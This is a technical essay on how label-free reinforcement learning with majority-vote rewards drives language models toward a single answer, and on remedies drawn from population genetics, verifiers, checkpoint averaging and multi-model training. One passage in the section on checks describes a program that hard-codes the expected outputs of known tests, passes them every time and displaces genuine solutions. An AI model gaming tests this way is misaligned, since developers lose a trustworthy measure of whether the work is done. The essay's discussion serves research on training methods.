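Training can keep a losing answer from disappearing by rewarding rare answers more. Geneticists call the natural version negative frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's fitness falls as it becomes more common. For example, many plants reject pollen that carries one of their own mating variants. Pollen with a rare variant can therefore fertilise more plants, which allows dozens of variants to persist.

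Like the bonuses in the previous section, a reward for rarity alone can preserve a correct minority answer but cannot select it over a wrong majority answer. Selecting the correct answer requires evidence of correctness other than agreement among the model's samples.

### Inverse-probability scaling

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes collapse to the factor p(a) in the expected change of an answer's logit, η × p(a) × (reward of a − average reward). The paper's remedy, IPS-GRPO, divides each reward by the answer's current probability:

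r̃(a) = r(a)/p(a).

The average scaled reward is then Σ p(a) × r(a)/p(a) = R, the sum of the original rewards over all possible answers. The expected change in the logit becomes

η × (r(a) − p(a) × R),

which is zero when p(a) = r(a)/R. Each answer therefore ends with a probability proportional to its reward. The paper proves that small expected updates lead there from any starting distribution.

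Suppose three answers have rewards of 1, 1 and 0.5 and start at 70, 10 and 20 percent. R is 2.5, so the logits change by −0.75η, +0.75η and 0, and the answers end at 40, 40 and 20 percent. Without the scaling, the logits would change by +0.07η, +0.01η and −0.08η, and the first answer's lead over the equally good second one would grow. The drawback of the scaling is that the average unscaled reward stays at 0.9, whereas ordinary training would raise it to 1 by eliminating the third answer.

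If the original reward is a majority vote, the scaling doesn't protect diversity. The winner has a reward of 1 and every other answer has 0, so the proportional distribution puts all its probability on the winner. Under GRPO, the scaling doesn't change the updates, because every winning sample in a group gets the same larger reward, the others still get 0, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in size. EMPO rewards an answer by the share of the group that gave it. The scaling cancels that share, so every answer scores 1, apart from very rare ones affected by a safeguard described below, and the model learns almost nothing.

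The method estimates p(a) from the group. Distinct answers of equal quality in the group then receive the same total reward, however many samples gave each one. An answer that doesn't appear still receives no reward. To stop single samples from causing huge updates, the method raises any frequency below a floor to that floor. With a floor of 0.2, no reward can grow more than fivefold.

The tests used Gemma-3 4B on puzzles with a known set of valid answers, such as finding every causal graph consistent with some observations. A program checked each answer. On the causal graph puzzles, groups of 4 recovered 18 percent of the valid answers, and groups of 16 with a floor of 0.2 recovered 44 percent. Larger groups did no better, and the effect of the floor was irregular.

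A separate experiment used a grid with two equally rewarded endpoints, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. Ordinary GRPO led almost entirely to the endpoint with 35 paths. IPS-GRPO kept reaching both endpoints but used only a few of the paths to each. In a language model, this would be like keeping several final answers but losing most of the ways of reasoning toward them.

### Rarity among correct responses

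Gai and colleagues pay for rarity only when a response is correct. Their differential smoothing counters the reinforcement bias described earlier by changing GRPO's advantage Â to

- Â − γ₁ log π(y) for a correct response,
- Â + γ₂ log π(y) for a wrong one.

The logarithm of a probability is negative, so a correct response gets a bonus and a wrong one gets a penalty, both of which are larger the less probable the response is. With γ₁ = 0.03, the paper's setting for the number puzzle Countdown, a correct response with a log-probability of −20 gains 0.6 and one at −40 gains 1.2.

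These rewards distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones because a general entropy bonus spreads probability over both. The effect of the entropy bonus depended on how many correct solutions a task had. It lowered pass@8 by 9 percent on logic puzzles, which had an average of 1.5 solutions, and raised it by 3.4 percent on Countdown, which had an average of 15.7.

Differential smoothing also kept its advantage at 8,192 samples per problem. The model trained with it solved 1.6 percentage points more problems than the untrained model, while the model trained with ordinary GRPO solved 3.8 points fewer.

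All these tests used labelled answers. If a majority vote supplied the labels, a correct minority response would count as wrong, and the rarer it was, the more the formula's extra term would push it down.

### Novel reasoning within the majority

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, keep the majority vote but also reward novelty. Their method, EVOL-RL, uses text embeddings to compare the reasoning in each response with that in the others. A response is novel if it differs from the average response on its side of the vote and has no near-duplicate anywhere in the group. Responses that match the majority answer receive a reward between 0.5 and 1, and the others receive between −1 and −0.5, with higher rewards for more novel responses in each range. A response without a valid numeric answer receives −1.

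The most novel minority response therefore still gets a lower reward than the least novel majority response. In a group of eight with five majority responses, three minority responses and evenly spread novelty scores, a plain majority vote gives each minority response an advantage of −1.29. EVOL-RL gives them advantages of −0.92, −1.25 and −1.58. A novel minority response still loses probability, but more slowly. With evenly spread scores, it could gain probability only if the majority answer made up less than a sixth of the group.

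When all the samples give the same answer, a plain majority vote gives every response an advantage of zero, but EVOL-RL's novelty reward still favours unusual reasoning over repeated reasoning. The method also adds an entropy bonus and loosens the upper limit on how far one update can raise a response's probability.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the 30 AIME 2024 problems without labels, then tested it on AIME 2025. Pass@1 was 5.5 percent before training, 4.6 percent after training with majority voting and 17.1 percent after training with EVOL-RL. Pass@16 fell from 30.0 to 18.5 percent with majority voting and rose to 42.0 percent with EVOL-RL. AIME 2025 is so small that a few problems account for much of the difference, but the pattern also held for a larger model and other training sets.

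Among questions whose majority answer was wrong, the share with at least one correct sample fell from 45 to 38 percent with majority voting and rose from 45 to 56 percent with EVOL-RL between steps 40 and 105 of training on MATH-500. The set of questions with wrong majorities can change during training, so these figures don't follow a fixed set of questions. Still, they are the most direct evidence that an agreement-based method can preserve correct answers outside the majority.

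The novelty reward was only partly responsible for the pass@16 results. When the model was trained on MATH-500, removing the novelty reward lowered pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 43 to 27 percent. When it was trained on AIME 2024 itself, removing the novelty reward lowered pass@16 from 41 to 36 percent, while removing the entropy bonus lowered it to 31 percent.

### Confidence and fixed targets

In *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Huang and Li (2026) replace the vote with a graded reward, DARE. It divides the number of samples that gave an answer by the average token entropy u of those samples, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Each answer also gets a bonus for rarity and confidence,

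α × (1 − its share of the group) × (1 − u), with α between 0 and 1.

Finally, DARE removes answers below a frequency threshold and recalculates the rewards of the rest.

This reward still favours common answers despite the bonus. If all answers have the same uncertainty u, raising an answer's share by one point raises the first part of its reward by one point and lowers the bonus by at most one point. With two equally uncertain answers, the bonus narrows the gap between their rewards, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels this effect, so the update is the same as under a majority vote.

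Confidence can reverse the order. Suppose a wrong answer has 60 percent of the samples with u = 0.5, and the correct one has 40 percent with u = 0.2. The first part of the reward is then 0.375 for the wrong answer and 0.625 for the correct one. This helps only where the model is more certain of correct answers than of wrong ones. Adding the rarity bonus to the first part of the reward had little effect, changing AIME 2024 accuracy by +0.6 points on one model and −0.4 on another.

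PowerFlow, the method of Chen and colleagues, uses neither votes nor labels. It trains the model toward a fixed distribution in which each response has a probability proportional to

p_base(y)^α,

where p_base is the probability under the starting model. An α above 1 sharpens the distribution, and one below 1 flattens it. Two responses at 60 and 40 percent would end at 84 and 16 percent with α = 4, the value used for base models, and at 55 and 45 percent with α = 0.5. The starting model stays fixed, so a response's target doesn't rise as training makes it more common, and sharpening stops at a known point.

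To reach the target, the method minimises the squared difference between the model's log-probability and α times the starting model's, with a learned constant for each question. It divides by response length because sharpening would otherwise favour very short responses. This correction shifts the target somewhat, but in a test on one model it kept about 91 percent of response pairs in the intended order.

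The target applies to whole responses, so sharpening doesn't always favour the majority answer. Suppose six equally long chains of reasoning, each with a probability of 10 percent, lead to answer A, and one chain with a probability of 40 percent leads to B. A starts with 60 percent of the probability, but with α = 4, B ends with about 98 percent, which is past the usual threshold for fixation.

### Results with and without labels

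The table gives the main results. Changes in pass@1 and pass@k are in percentage points.

| Method | Reward in the tests | pass@1 | pass@k or other measure of variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS-GRPO | Program checks and task scores | Not measured | Valid answers found, compared with GRPO: 44% against 16% (causal graphs), 90% against 32% (3D shapes), 61% against 10% (logical formulas) |
| Differential smoothing | Labels | +0.2 to +2.9 over GRPO | pass@64: +0.5 to +6.7 |
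| EVOL-RL | Majority vote | +5.3 over majority voting | pass@16: +11.8 |
| DARE | Agreement weighted by confidence | +2.0 to +2.6 over majority voting on small models, +0.6 to +0.9 on larger ones | Not measured |
| PowerFlow | Starting model's probabilities | +1.0 over majority voting, −0.2 against GRPO with labels (7B model) | Variety of solution strategies, scored by another model: 4.05, against 3.93 for GRPO with labels |

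Of the five, only EVOL-RL was tested under both kinds of reward. When Zhou and colleagues added its three components to GRPO with correct labels, pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose by 8.5 points and pass@16 by 12.7.

The comparison between PowerFlow and majority voting is less controlled than the others because Chen and colleagues used a published majority-vote model instead of training one on the same questions.

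### Checks that don't depend on popularity

A test suite gives the same result for a piece of code whether that code appears in one sample in a thousand or in every sample. The reward r(a) therefore stays constant as p(a) rises, which breaks the loop that drives agreement rewards. He et al. also give the examples of a proof checker such as Lean, which verifies each step of a formal proof, and a numerical calculation at a few points, which can test a proposed integral. In these cases, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. The checker also doesn't weaken as the model changes, because it isn't part of the model.

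A reward can favour a wrong answer even if it doesn't grow as that answer becomes common. A program that stores the expected outputs of three known tests passes them every time, and this steady full reward is enough for it to replace genuine solutions that sometimes fail. But developers can add a test that the false solution fails, which lowers its reward at once, even at fixation. Genuine solutions can then recover if the model still produces some.

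Tool verification is often less reliable than the tool, because the model itself translates the question into something the tool can check. If the model misreads "between 20 and 30" as including 30, a program it writes to check its answer may contain the same mistake, and running the program will then confirm the wrong answer. Likewise, Lean establishes that a proof is valid for the formal statement, but that statement may not match the original question.

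Nor does an accurate check preserve variety, because common correct answers still gain on rare ones under any correctness reward.

### Self-verification

He and colleagues tested whether a model could provide such a check itself. In Countdown, the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. Checking an expression takes only arithmetic, so it is easier than searching for a correct one. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. After writing a solution, the model answered a second prompt about whether the solution was correct, and its answer was the reward.

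Both models reached higher accuracy than with a reward based on trajectory-level entropy. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model found solutions that it wrongly accepted. The verdicts' accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50 percent, while the true success rate kept rising.

The choice of prompt made a large difference. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of two verification prompts. The instruction-tuned version learned with both, and its accuracy rose from about 60 to over 80 percent.

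He and colleagues class this as an external reward, which I think is too generous. The same changing weights produce both the solutions and the verdicts, so nothing guarantees that the verdicts stay reliable. Still, the experiment shows that a model's judgement of content can be a better guide than its confidence when checking is easy. Countdown is close to the best case, and many questions have no comparably simple test.

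### Training a verifier on majority votes

Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, train one model to solve problems and to verify solutions, without labels for either task. For each question:

1. The model writes 32 solutions, and the most frequent answer becomes the provisional label.
2. The model judges some of the solutions that reached this answer. Training skips the question unless more than half of the verdicts are positive.
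3. The model also judges a solution with the least frequent answer.
4. GRPO rewards solutions that match the label, verdicts that accept the majority answer and verdicts that reject the rarest one. It also rewards the model for revising a rejected solution so that it matches the label.

On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, reward accuracy under ordinary majority voting fell from about 95 to 80 percent, while label accuracy stayed near 70 percent. With CoVerRL, reward accuracy stayed above 90 percent and label accuracy rose from 75 to 88 percent. CoVerRL skips some questions, so part of the rise in label accuracy may come from leaving out hard ones.

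The trained models also did better on new attempts. Across three models, average first-attempt accuracy on four benchmarks was 2.7 to 3.8 points higher than with majority voting. Letting the model check and revise its answers added another 1.8 to 2.1 points. On MATH-500, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts rose from 54 to 86.5 percent. The only decline was for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the science test GPQA, from 56.9 to 55.2 percent.

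When the verifier rejects a wrong majority answer, skipping the question only prevents further harm. Unlike the judge in Shen and colleagues' experiments, the verifier cannot promote a correct minority answer.

### When a verifier shares the model's errors

CoVerRL's verifier learns from how popular each answer is, even though it can still detect a popular mistake if the signs of good reasoning are similar across questions. The majority answer is usually right and the rarest answer usually wrong, so on most questions the verifier learns to tell sound solutions from faulty ones. It may then recognise a familiar arithmetic slip on a question where that slip produced the majority answer.

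This works only if a mistake that wins the vote on some questions loses it on others. Suppose a model consistently forgets to check that a square root is defined. Solutions with this error will win the vote on many questions, and the verifier will learn to accept them. Training will also teach the verifier to reject the correct answer on questions where that answer is the rarest.

Suppose the majority answer is right on 70 of 100 questions, and the verifier accepts 90 percent of the right answers and 30 percent of the wrong ones. Training keeps 63 right labels and 9 wrong ones, so label accuracy rises from 70 to 87.5 percent. If the verifier shares the model's errors and also accepts 90 percent of the wrong answers, training keeps 63 right labels and 27 wrong ones, and accuracy stays at 70 percent. Sampling more verdicts from the verifier would not help, because repeated sampling reduces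 chance errors but not shared ones.

Fixation also deprives the verifier of answers to learn to reject. When all 32 solutions to a question give the same answer, the verifier is rewarded only for accepting it. A verifier trained mostly on such questions could learn to accept everything. The high label accuracy that Pan and colleagues report suggests this did not happen in their runs. Regularly checking the verifier against a small set of correct labels would reveal this failure, which agreement between the solver and the verifier would hide.

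### Rare nonsense and questions of value

Most rare answers to a difficult question are wrong. Suppose that 40 of 64 samples give a popular wrong answer, ten give the correct one, and 14 give unrelated errors that each appear once. If inverse-probability scaling treated all 16 distinct answers as equally good, each would receive the same total reward. The correct answer would get a sixteenth of the reward, and the one-off errors would together get seven eighths.

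Removing answers with a frequency below 5 percent, as in Du and colleagues' pruning step, would leave only the popular wrong answer and the correct one. But it would also remove a correct answer that appeared only once. No frequency threshold can distinguish a rare correct answer from an equally rare wrong one. Novelty of reasoning has the same weakness, since a confused argument can also be very different from the others.

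A good checker solves this problem for mathematics and code, but many questions of value have no such checker. A program can test whether a tax proposal would raise the promised revenue, but not whether the tax would be fair. A judge can score how well a response argues for its position, but the judge's standards may favour one side. Flattening the answer distribution can restore views that training suppressed, but developers may have suppressed some of them for good reason. Chen and colleagues warn that PowerFlow with α below 1 could bring back harmful content removed by safety training.

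With inverse-probability scaling, the rewards set the final proportions of the model's answers, so developers choose those proportions explicitly when they set the rewards. If three positions on a moral question earn equal rewards, the model will end up giving each a third of the time. If each position's reward is its support in an opinion survey, say 60, 30 and 10 percent, the model will reproduce those shares. The survey is evidence from outside the model, but it measures what people believe, and developers still have to decide whether a model should answer in those proportions.

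## Separate models, merging and fresh data

The remedies so far mostly try to preserve alternative behaviours within one model. Natural populations can also keep variety by living apart, and developers could copy this by training several models instead of one.

### Subdivision and migration

If 100 isolated populations each start with a neutral variant A at 30 percent, drift eventually fixes A in about 30 of them and removes it from the other 70. Each population then has only one variant, but two gene copies from different populations still differ about 42 percent of the time, as they did at the start.

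Geneticists measure this with the fixation index,

F_ST = 1 − (heterozygosity within populations) / (total heterozygosity),

which is 0 when all populations have the same mix and 1 when each has fixed a single variant. Migration lowers it. In Sewall Wright's island model, if m gene copies arrive in each population from outside every generation, the index settles near 1/(2m + 1). A single migrant per generation therefore keeps about two thirds of the total variety within each population. If the migrants come only from the other populations, the whole set slowly drifts to fixation like one large population. An outside source that never changes prevents this.

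Isolation preserves diversity only if different populations fix different variants. If selection favours the same variant everywhere, even fully isolated populations all end up with it.

### Models that learn from generated text

The Wright–Fisher model applies most directly to language models trained on text that earlier models wrote, because each generation learns from a sample of the previous generation's text. Results on this kind of training concern copying, with no reward for agreement.

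*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* considers a collection of M words. In each generation, a random fraction α of the words gives way to new ones, drawn according to the current word frequencies. The fraction α doesn't change a word's chance of eventually taking over, only the speed of drift, through the effective population size

N_e = M / (α(2 − α)).

With 100,000 words and α = 0.25, N_e is about 229,000. The paper's formula gives half that because it counts individuals with two gene copies each.

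Even drift this slow can eliminate rare words. A word that occurs once has a 19 percent chance of disappearing in one generation if a quarter of the text is replaced (α = 0.25), and a 37 percent chance if all of it is. One experiment trained a simple model, which predicts each word from the previous two, on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction and then on its own output for 12 generations. With full replacement, 47 percent of the vocabulary and 21 percent of the three-word sequences survived. At α = 0.25, the figures were 86 and 72 percent.

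Neural networks can lose diversity more slowly or faster than the Wright–Fisher model of pure drift predicts. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, two networks that generate sequences lost diversity more slowly because they gave some probability to items missing from their training data. A network that generates images lost diversity faster because it produced its most common outputs too often. After 15 generations of training on its own handwritten digits, it produced only one of the original 30 kinds. Adding a mutation rate to the Wright–Fisher model reproduced the slower loss, and adding a sampling temperature reproduced the faster loss.

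Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, likewise use the Wright–Fisher model to explain how language models lose diversity when they learn from their own text. For image generators, they needed a model of selection because the images shifted steadily in one direction. The images became blurry when the prompt guided the generator weakly, and oversaturated and repetitive when it guided the generator strongly.

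### Fresh data in each generation

Real data can act as migration from a source that doesn't change. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* adds m real samples to n generated ones in each generation of its exact copying model. When m is much smaller than n, diversity settles at 2m/(2m + 1) of that of the real data. One real sample per generation keeps two thirds of the diversity and ten keep 95 percent, whether the model also learns from 200 generated samples or two million. A larger generated sample weakens drift but also makes the real samples a smaller share of the total, and the two effects cancel.

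Keeping a particular rare item takes far more data than keeping average diversity. An item that makes up one in 10,000 real samples has only a 63 percent chance of appearing in a batch of 10,000. The range of topics in the real data also affects how many rare items survive. When all the real samples came from one of ten topics, about half of that topic's rare items survived, compared with 7 percent when the same number of samples covered all ten.

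Real data also protected the network that drew digits, which kept all 30 kinds when 10 percent of its training images were real. But even 90 percent real images did not stop the decline in Yoon and colleagues' experiments, where the measured distance between the generated images and the originals doubled within six rounds.

The rule that ten real samples are enough therefore shouldn't be applied to an agreement reward. The rule relies on drift weakening as the generated sample grows, and selection doesn't weaken in this way. Fresh data would have to counteract the reward with about equal strength, like the smoothing terms discussed earlier. A handful of real examples in a very large training set probably wouldn't be enough to do that.

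### Several models sharing their text

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, compared groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 language models that learned from one another's text. The models started as copies of the same small pretrained model. Each received an equal slice of a fixed set of Wikipedia text, trained on it and wrote continuations. Hodel and West then pooled the continuations, shuffled them and divided them among the models for the next round of training.

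The test was how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text. The single model did best at first, since it had the most training data, but it soon got worse. Over ten rounds, the group of four had the best average score, and the best group size increased with the number of rounds. Using several models instead of one helped more when the models were larger.

This supports using several models, but it does not test isolation, because the models exchanged all their text after every round. The score does not measure variety directly. The models also wrote by searching for highly probable continuations, so part of the decline probably came from selection for common text rather than drift.

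### Conventions among interacting models

Models can also settle on one answer by copying one another's choices, without any training. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) studies a game in which copies of a language model choose labels for an object. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker passes a label to a randomly chosen listener, which stores it in memory and becomes more likely to use it later. No label is correct or earns a reward. Even so, 24 copies of GPT-4o converged on one of three nonsense labels, and different runs ended with different labels.

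In Tanaka's mathematical version, each message contains m labels drawn from the speaker's distribution, and the listener moves a fraction α of the way toward it. Suppose two labels start out equally common, but speakers have a slight bias toward the first, which adds h to its log-odds. The first label then wins with probability of about

1 / (1 + exp(−Γ)), where Γ = mNh/α.

This is Kimura's formula for a constant advantage and a starting frequency of one half. With h = 0.01, α = 0.2 and one label per message, the favoured label wins 60 percent of the time in a group of 8 and practically always in a group of 800. With four labels per message, it wins 83 percent of the time in the group of 8. Larger groups and longer messages reduce the effect of chance, while faster learning (a larger α) increases it.

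The experiments followed this pattern. When GPT-4o models chose between "Dog" and "Cat", the winner varied between runs in groups of 8, but "Cat" won consistently in groups of 800. With nonsense labels, the number of interactions needed for agreement grew roughly as the square of the group size, for both GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. That test covered groups of 2 to 32 models, with only five runs per size.

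A small group of models can agree purely by chance, and a large group can agree because all its members share a slight bias. If that bias favours a wrong answer, adding more models makes the group more likely to settle on it.

### Averaging an early and a late checkpoint

Dang and colleagues restored variety by combining two versions of the same model. Their method, WiSE-FT, averages the weights of an early and a late checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning:

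w = ½ × w(early) + ½ × w(late).

The early checkpoint usually came from the end of the first pass through the data. As fine-tuning continued, pass@1 kept rising, while pass@k for larger k peaked early and then fell. In the averaged models, both kept rising. With a suitable mix of the two checkpoints, the averaged model had higher pass@1 than the late checkpoint and higher pass@k than the early one. GRPO with correct labels also reached higher accuracy with less data when it started from the averaged model than from either checkpoint.

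Dang and colleagues explain the effect on pass@k by how evenly accuracy is spread across questions. If a model answers each of two questions correctly half the time, its average pass@1 is 50 percent and its average pass@8 is 99.6 percent. If it always answers one correctly and never the other, both averages are 50 percent. Fine-tuning pushed questions toward these extremes, and averaging the weights partly reversed this. Raising the sampling temperature also made accuracy more even, but lowered it overall.

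In the earlier hypothetical run on the Australian question, majority-vote training moved Sydney from 40 to 95 percent and Canberra from 35 to 3 percent. If each answer has its own logit, averaging the weights from before and after training also averages the logits, which would give Sydney 78 percent and Canberra 13 percent. Canberra's pass@8 would rise from 22 to 67 percent, but Sydney would still lead because it led in both checkpoints. More majority-vote training would push Canberra down again.

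WiSE-FT produces one model with one answer distribution, so all the answers compete again. It is therefore not a form of subdivision, where an answer that disappears from one model can survive in another. Dang and colleagues tested the method on supervised fine-tuning, so its value after self-rewarded training is unknown.

### Merging separate lineages

Merging models with different training histories is riskier. In one experiment from *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, three lineages of language models each learned one new skill per generation for six generations. The table gives the best lineage's final accuracy across all six skills.

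| Merging rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 80% |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged model | 79% |
| Merge with the lineage's own version from three generations earlier | 66% |
| Merge with another lineage every generation | 27% |

Replacing the weakest lineage with a copy of the strongest after each generation sped up early progress but did not raise the final level.

Merging did help in a simpler case, where three small models had each learned a different skill. The merged model scored 65 percent overall, compared with 59 percent for the best single model. The damage from merging came mainly from pairs that had learned conflicting ways to answer the same kind of question, such as "yes" or "no" in one model and "1" or "2" in the other. The more often two models disagreed, the worse their merged version tended to be.

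This is a problem for any plan to train models separately and merge them afterwards. If the models have settled on different answers to the same question, the differences worth keeping are the kind that make merging harmful. Keeping the models separate and sending each question to the right one avoids this. On hard tasks, that approach scored 50 percent, compared with 41 percent for averaging the weights, but it requires knowing which model to trust on each question.

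### Models that vote on one another's answers

Few of these results involve an agreement reward. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* simulates 60 agents that earned fitness by agreeing with one another and converged on a confident but poor solution. As the paper acknowledges, that result follows almost directly from the fitness rule.

In *Wisdom of the Crowd*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested real language models, training four from different developers on 700 unlabelled mathematics problems. All four models voted on each problem, and the winning answer became the label for every model. The table gives the accuracy of the four models' combined vote, averaged over four benchmarks.

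| Training | Accuracy of the combined vote |
|---|---|
| None | 48.7% |
| Each model on its own majority votes | 48.1% |
| All models on the combined vote | 50.9% |

Individual models scored between 0.15 and 1.5 points higher when trained on the combined vote than when trained on their own votes. These modest gains suggest that models with different errors can correct one another. On AIME 2024, all four models scored higher after this training, but their combined vote was right on 20 percent of problems both before and after.

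Yuan and colleagues argue that the models' biases are independent and cancel on average. Suppose three models each favour the right one of two answers on 70 percent of questions. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right on 78 percent. If all three favour the wrong answer on the same questions, the vote is right on only 70 percent. Models with a common origin are likely to be closer to the second case, and most publicly available models descend from a few base models.

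The voting rule carries a further risk, because it gives more weight to a model whose samples agree. Suppose three models each produce 100 samples. One gives the same wrong answer in 95 of them, while the other two each give the right answer in 50 and scatter the rest across different wrong answers. The right answer would win an unweighted vote by 100 to 95, but lose the weighted vote by 90 to 50. A model that has fixed on a wrong answer could therefore spread it to the others.

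Training on a combined vote also reduces the variety among models that the vote depends on. Every model trains toward the same label, so their answers become more alike and their later votes provide less independent information.

### Independent runs and archived checkpoints

Developers could instead train several copies of one model separately, with different random seeds. All the copies start with the same leading answer, so they end up with different answers only if chance overturns the lead in some of them. The lock-in law of Hwang and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how often this happens. The table assumes two answers, groups of eight, η = 0.1 and no effects from other questions.

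| Runner-up's starting probability | Wins a given run | Wins at least one of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 40% | 99% |
| 48% | 30% | 97% |
| 45% | 10% | 65% |
| 40% | 0.5% | under 5% |

Training with separate seeds can preserve a close runner-up but rarely one that starts well behind. At η = 0.01, even an answer that starts at 48 percent has only about a 40 percent chance of winning at least one of ten runs. A majority vote among the finished models would usually discard the runner-up. If it wins 30 percent of runs, for example, it has only a 10 percent chance of winning a majority of nine. Finding out whether the runner-up is correct would require an independent check, and ten runs take ten times as much compute as one.

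Keeping an archived checkpoint takes fewer resources and protects more answers. If the starting model gave an answer 40 percent of the time, a saved copy still will, however later training changes the current model. If a reliable checker becomes available, it can be used to find correct answers in the old model's samples that the current model no longer gives.

An old checkpoint can also supply the training labels. Shafayat and colleagues found training much more stable when the labels came from the starting model. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes Co-rewarding, a related method that can take its labels from a moving average of the model's recent weights. The average responds slowly to a sudden change in the model, but if the change persists, the average eventually collapses too. A frozen checkpoint avoids this, but it keeps supplying the wrong label wherever its majority answer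 was wrong.
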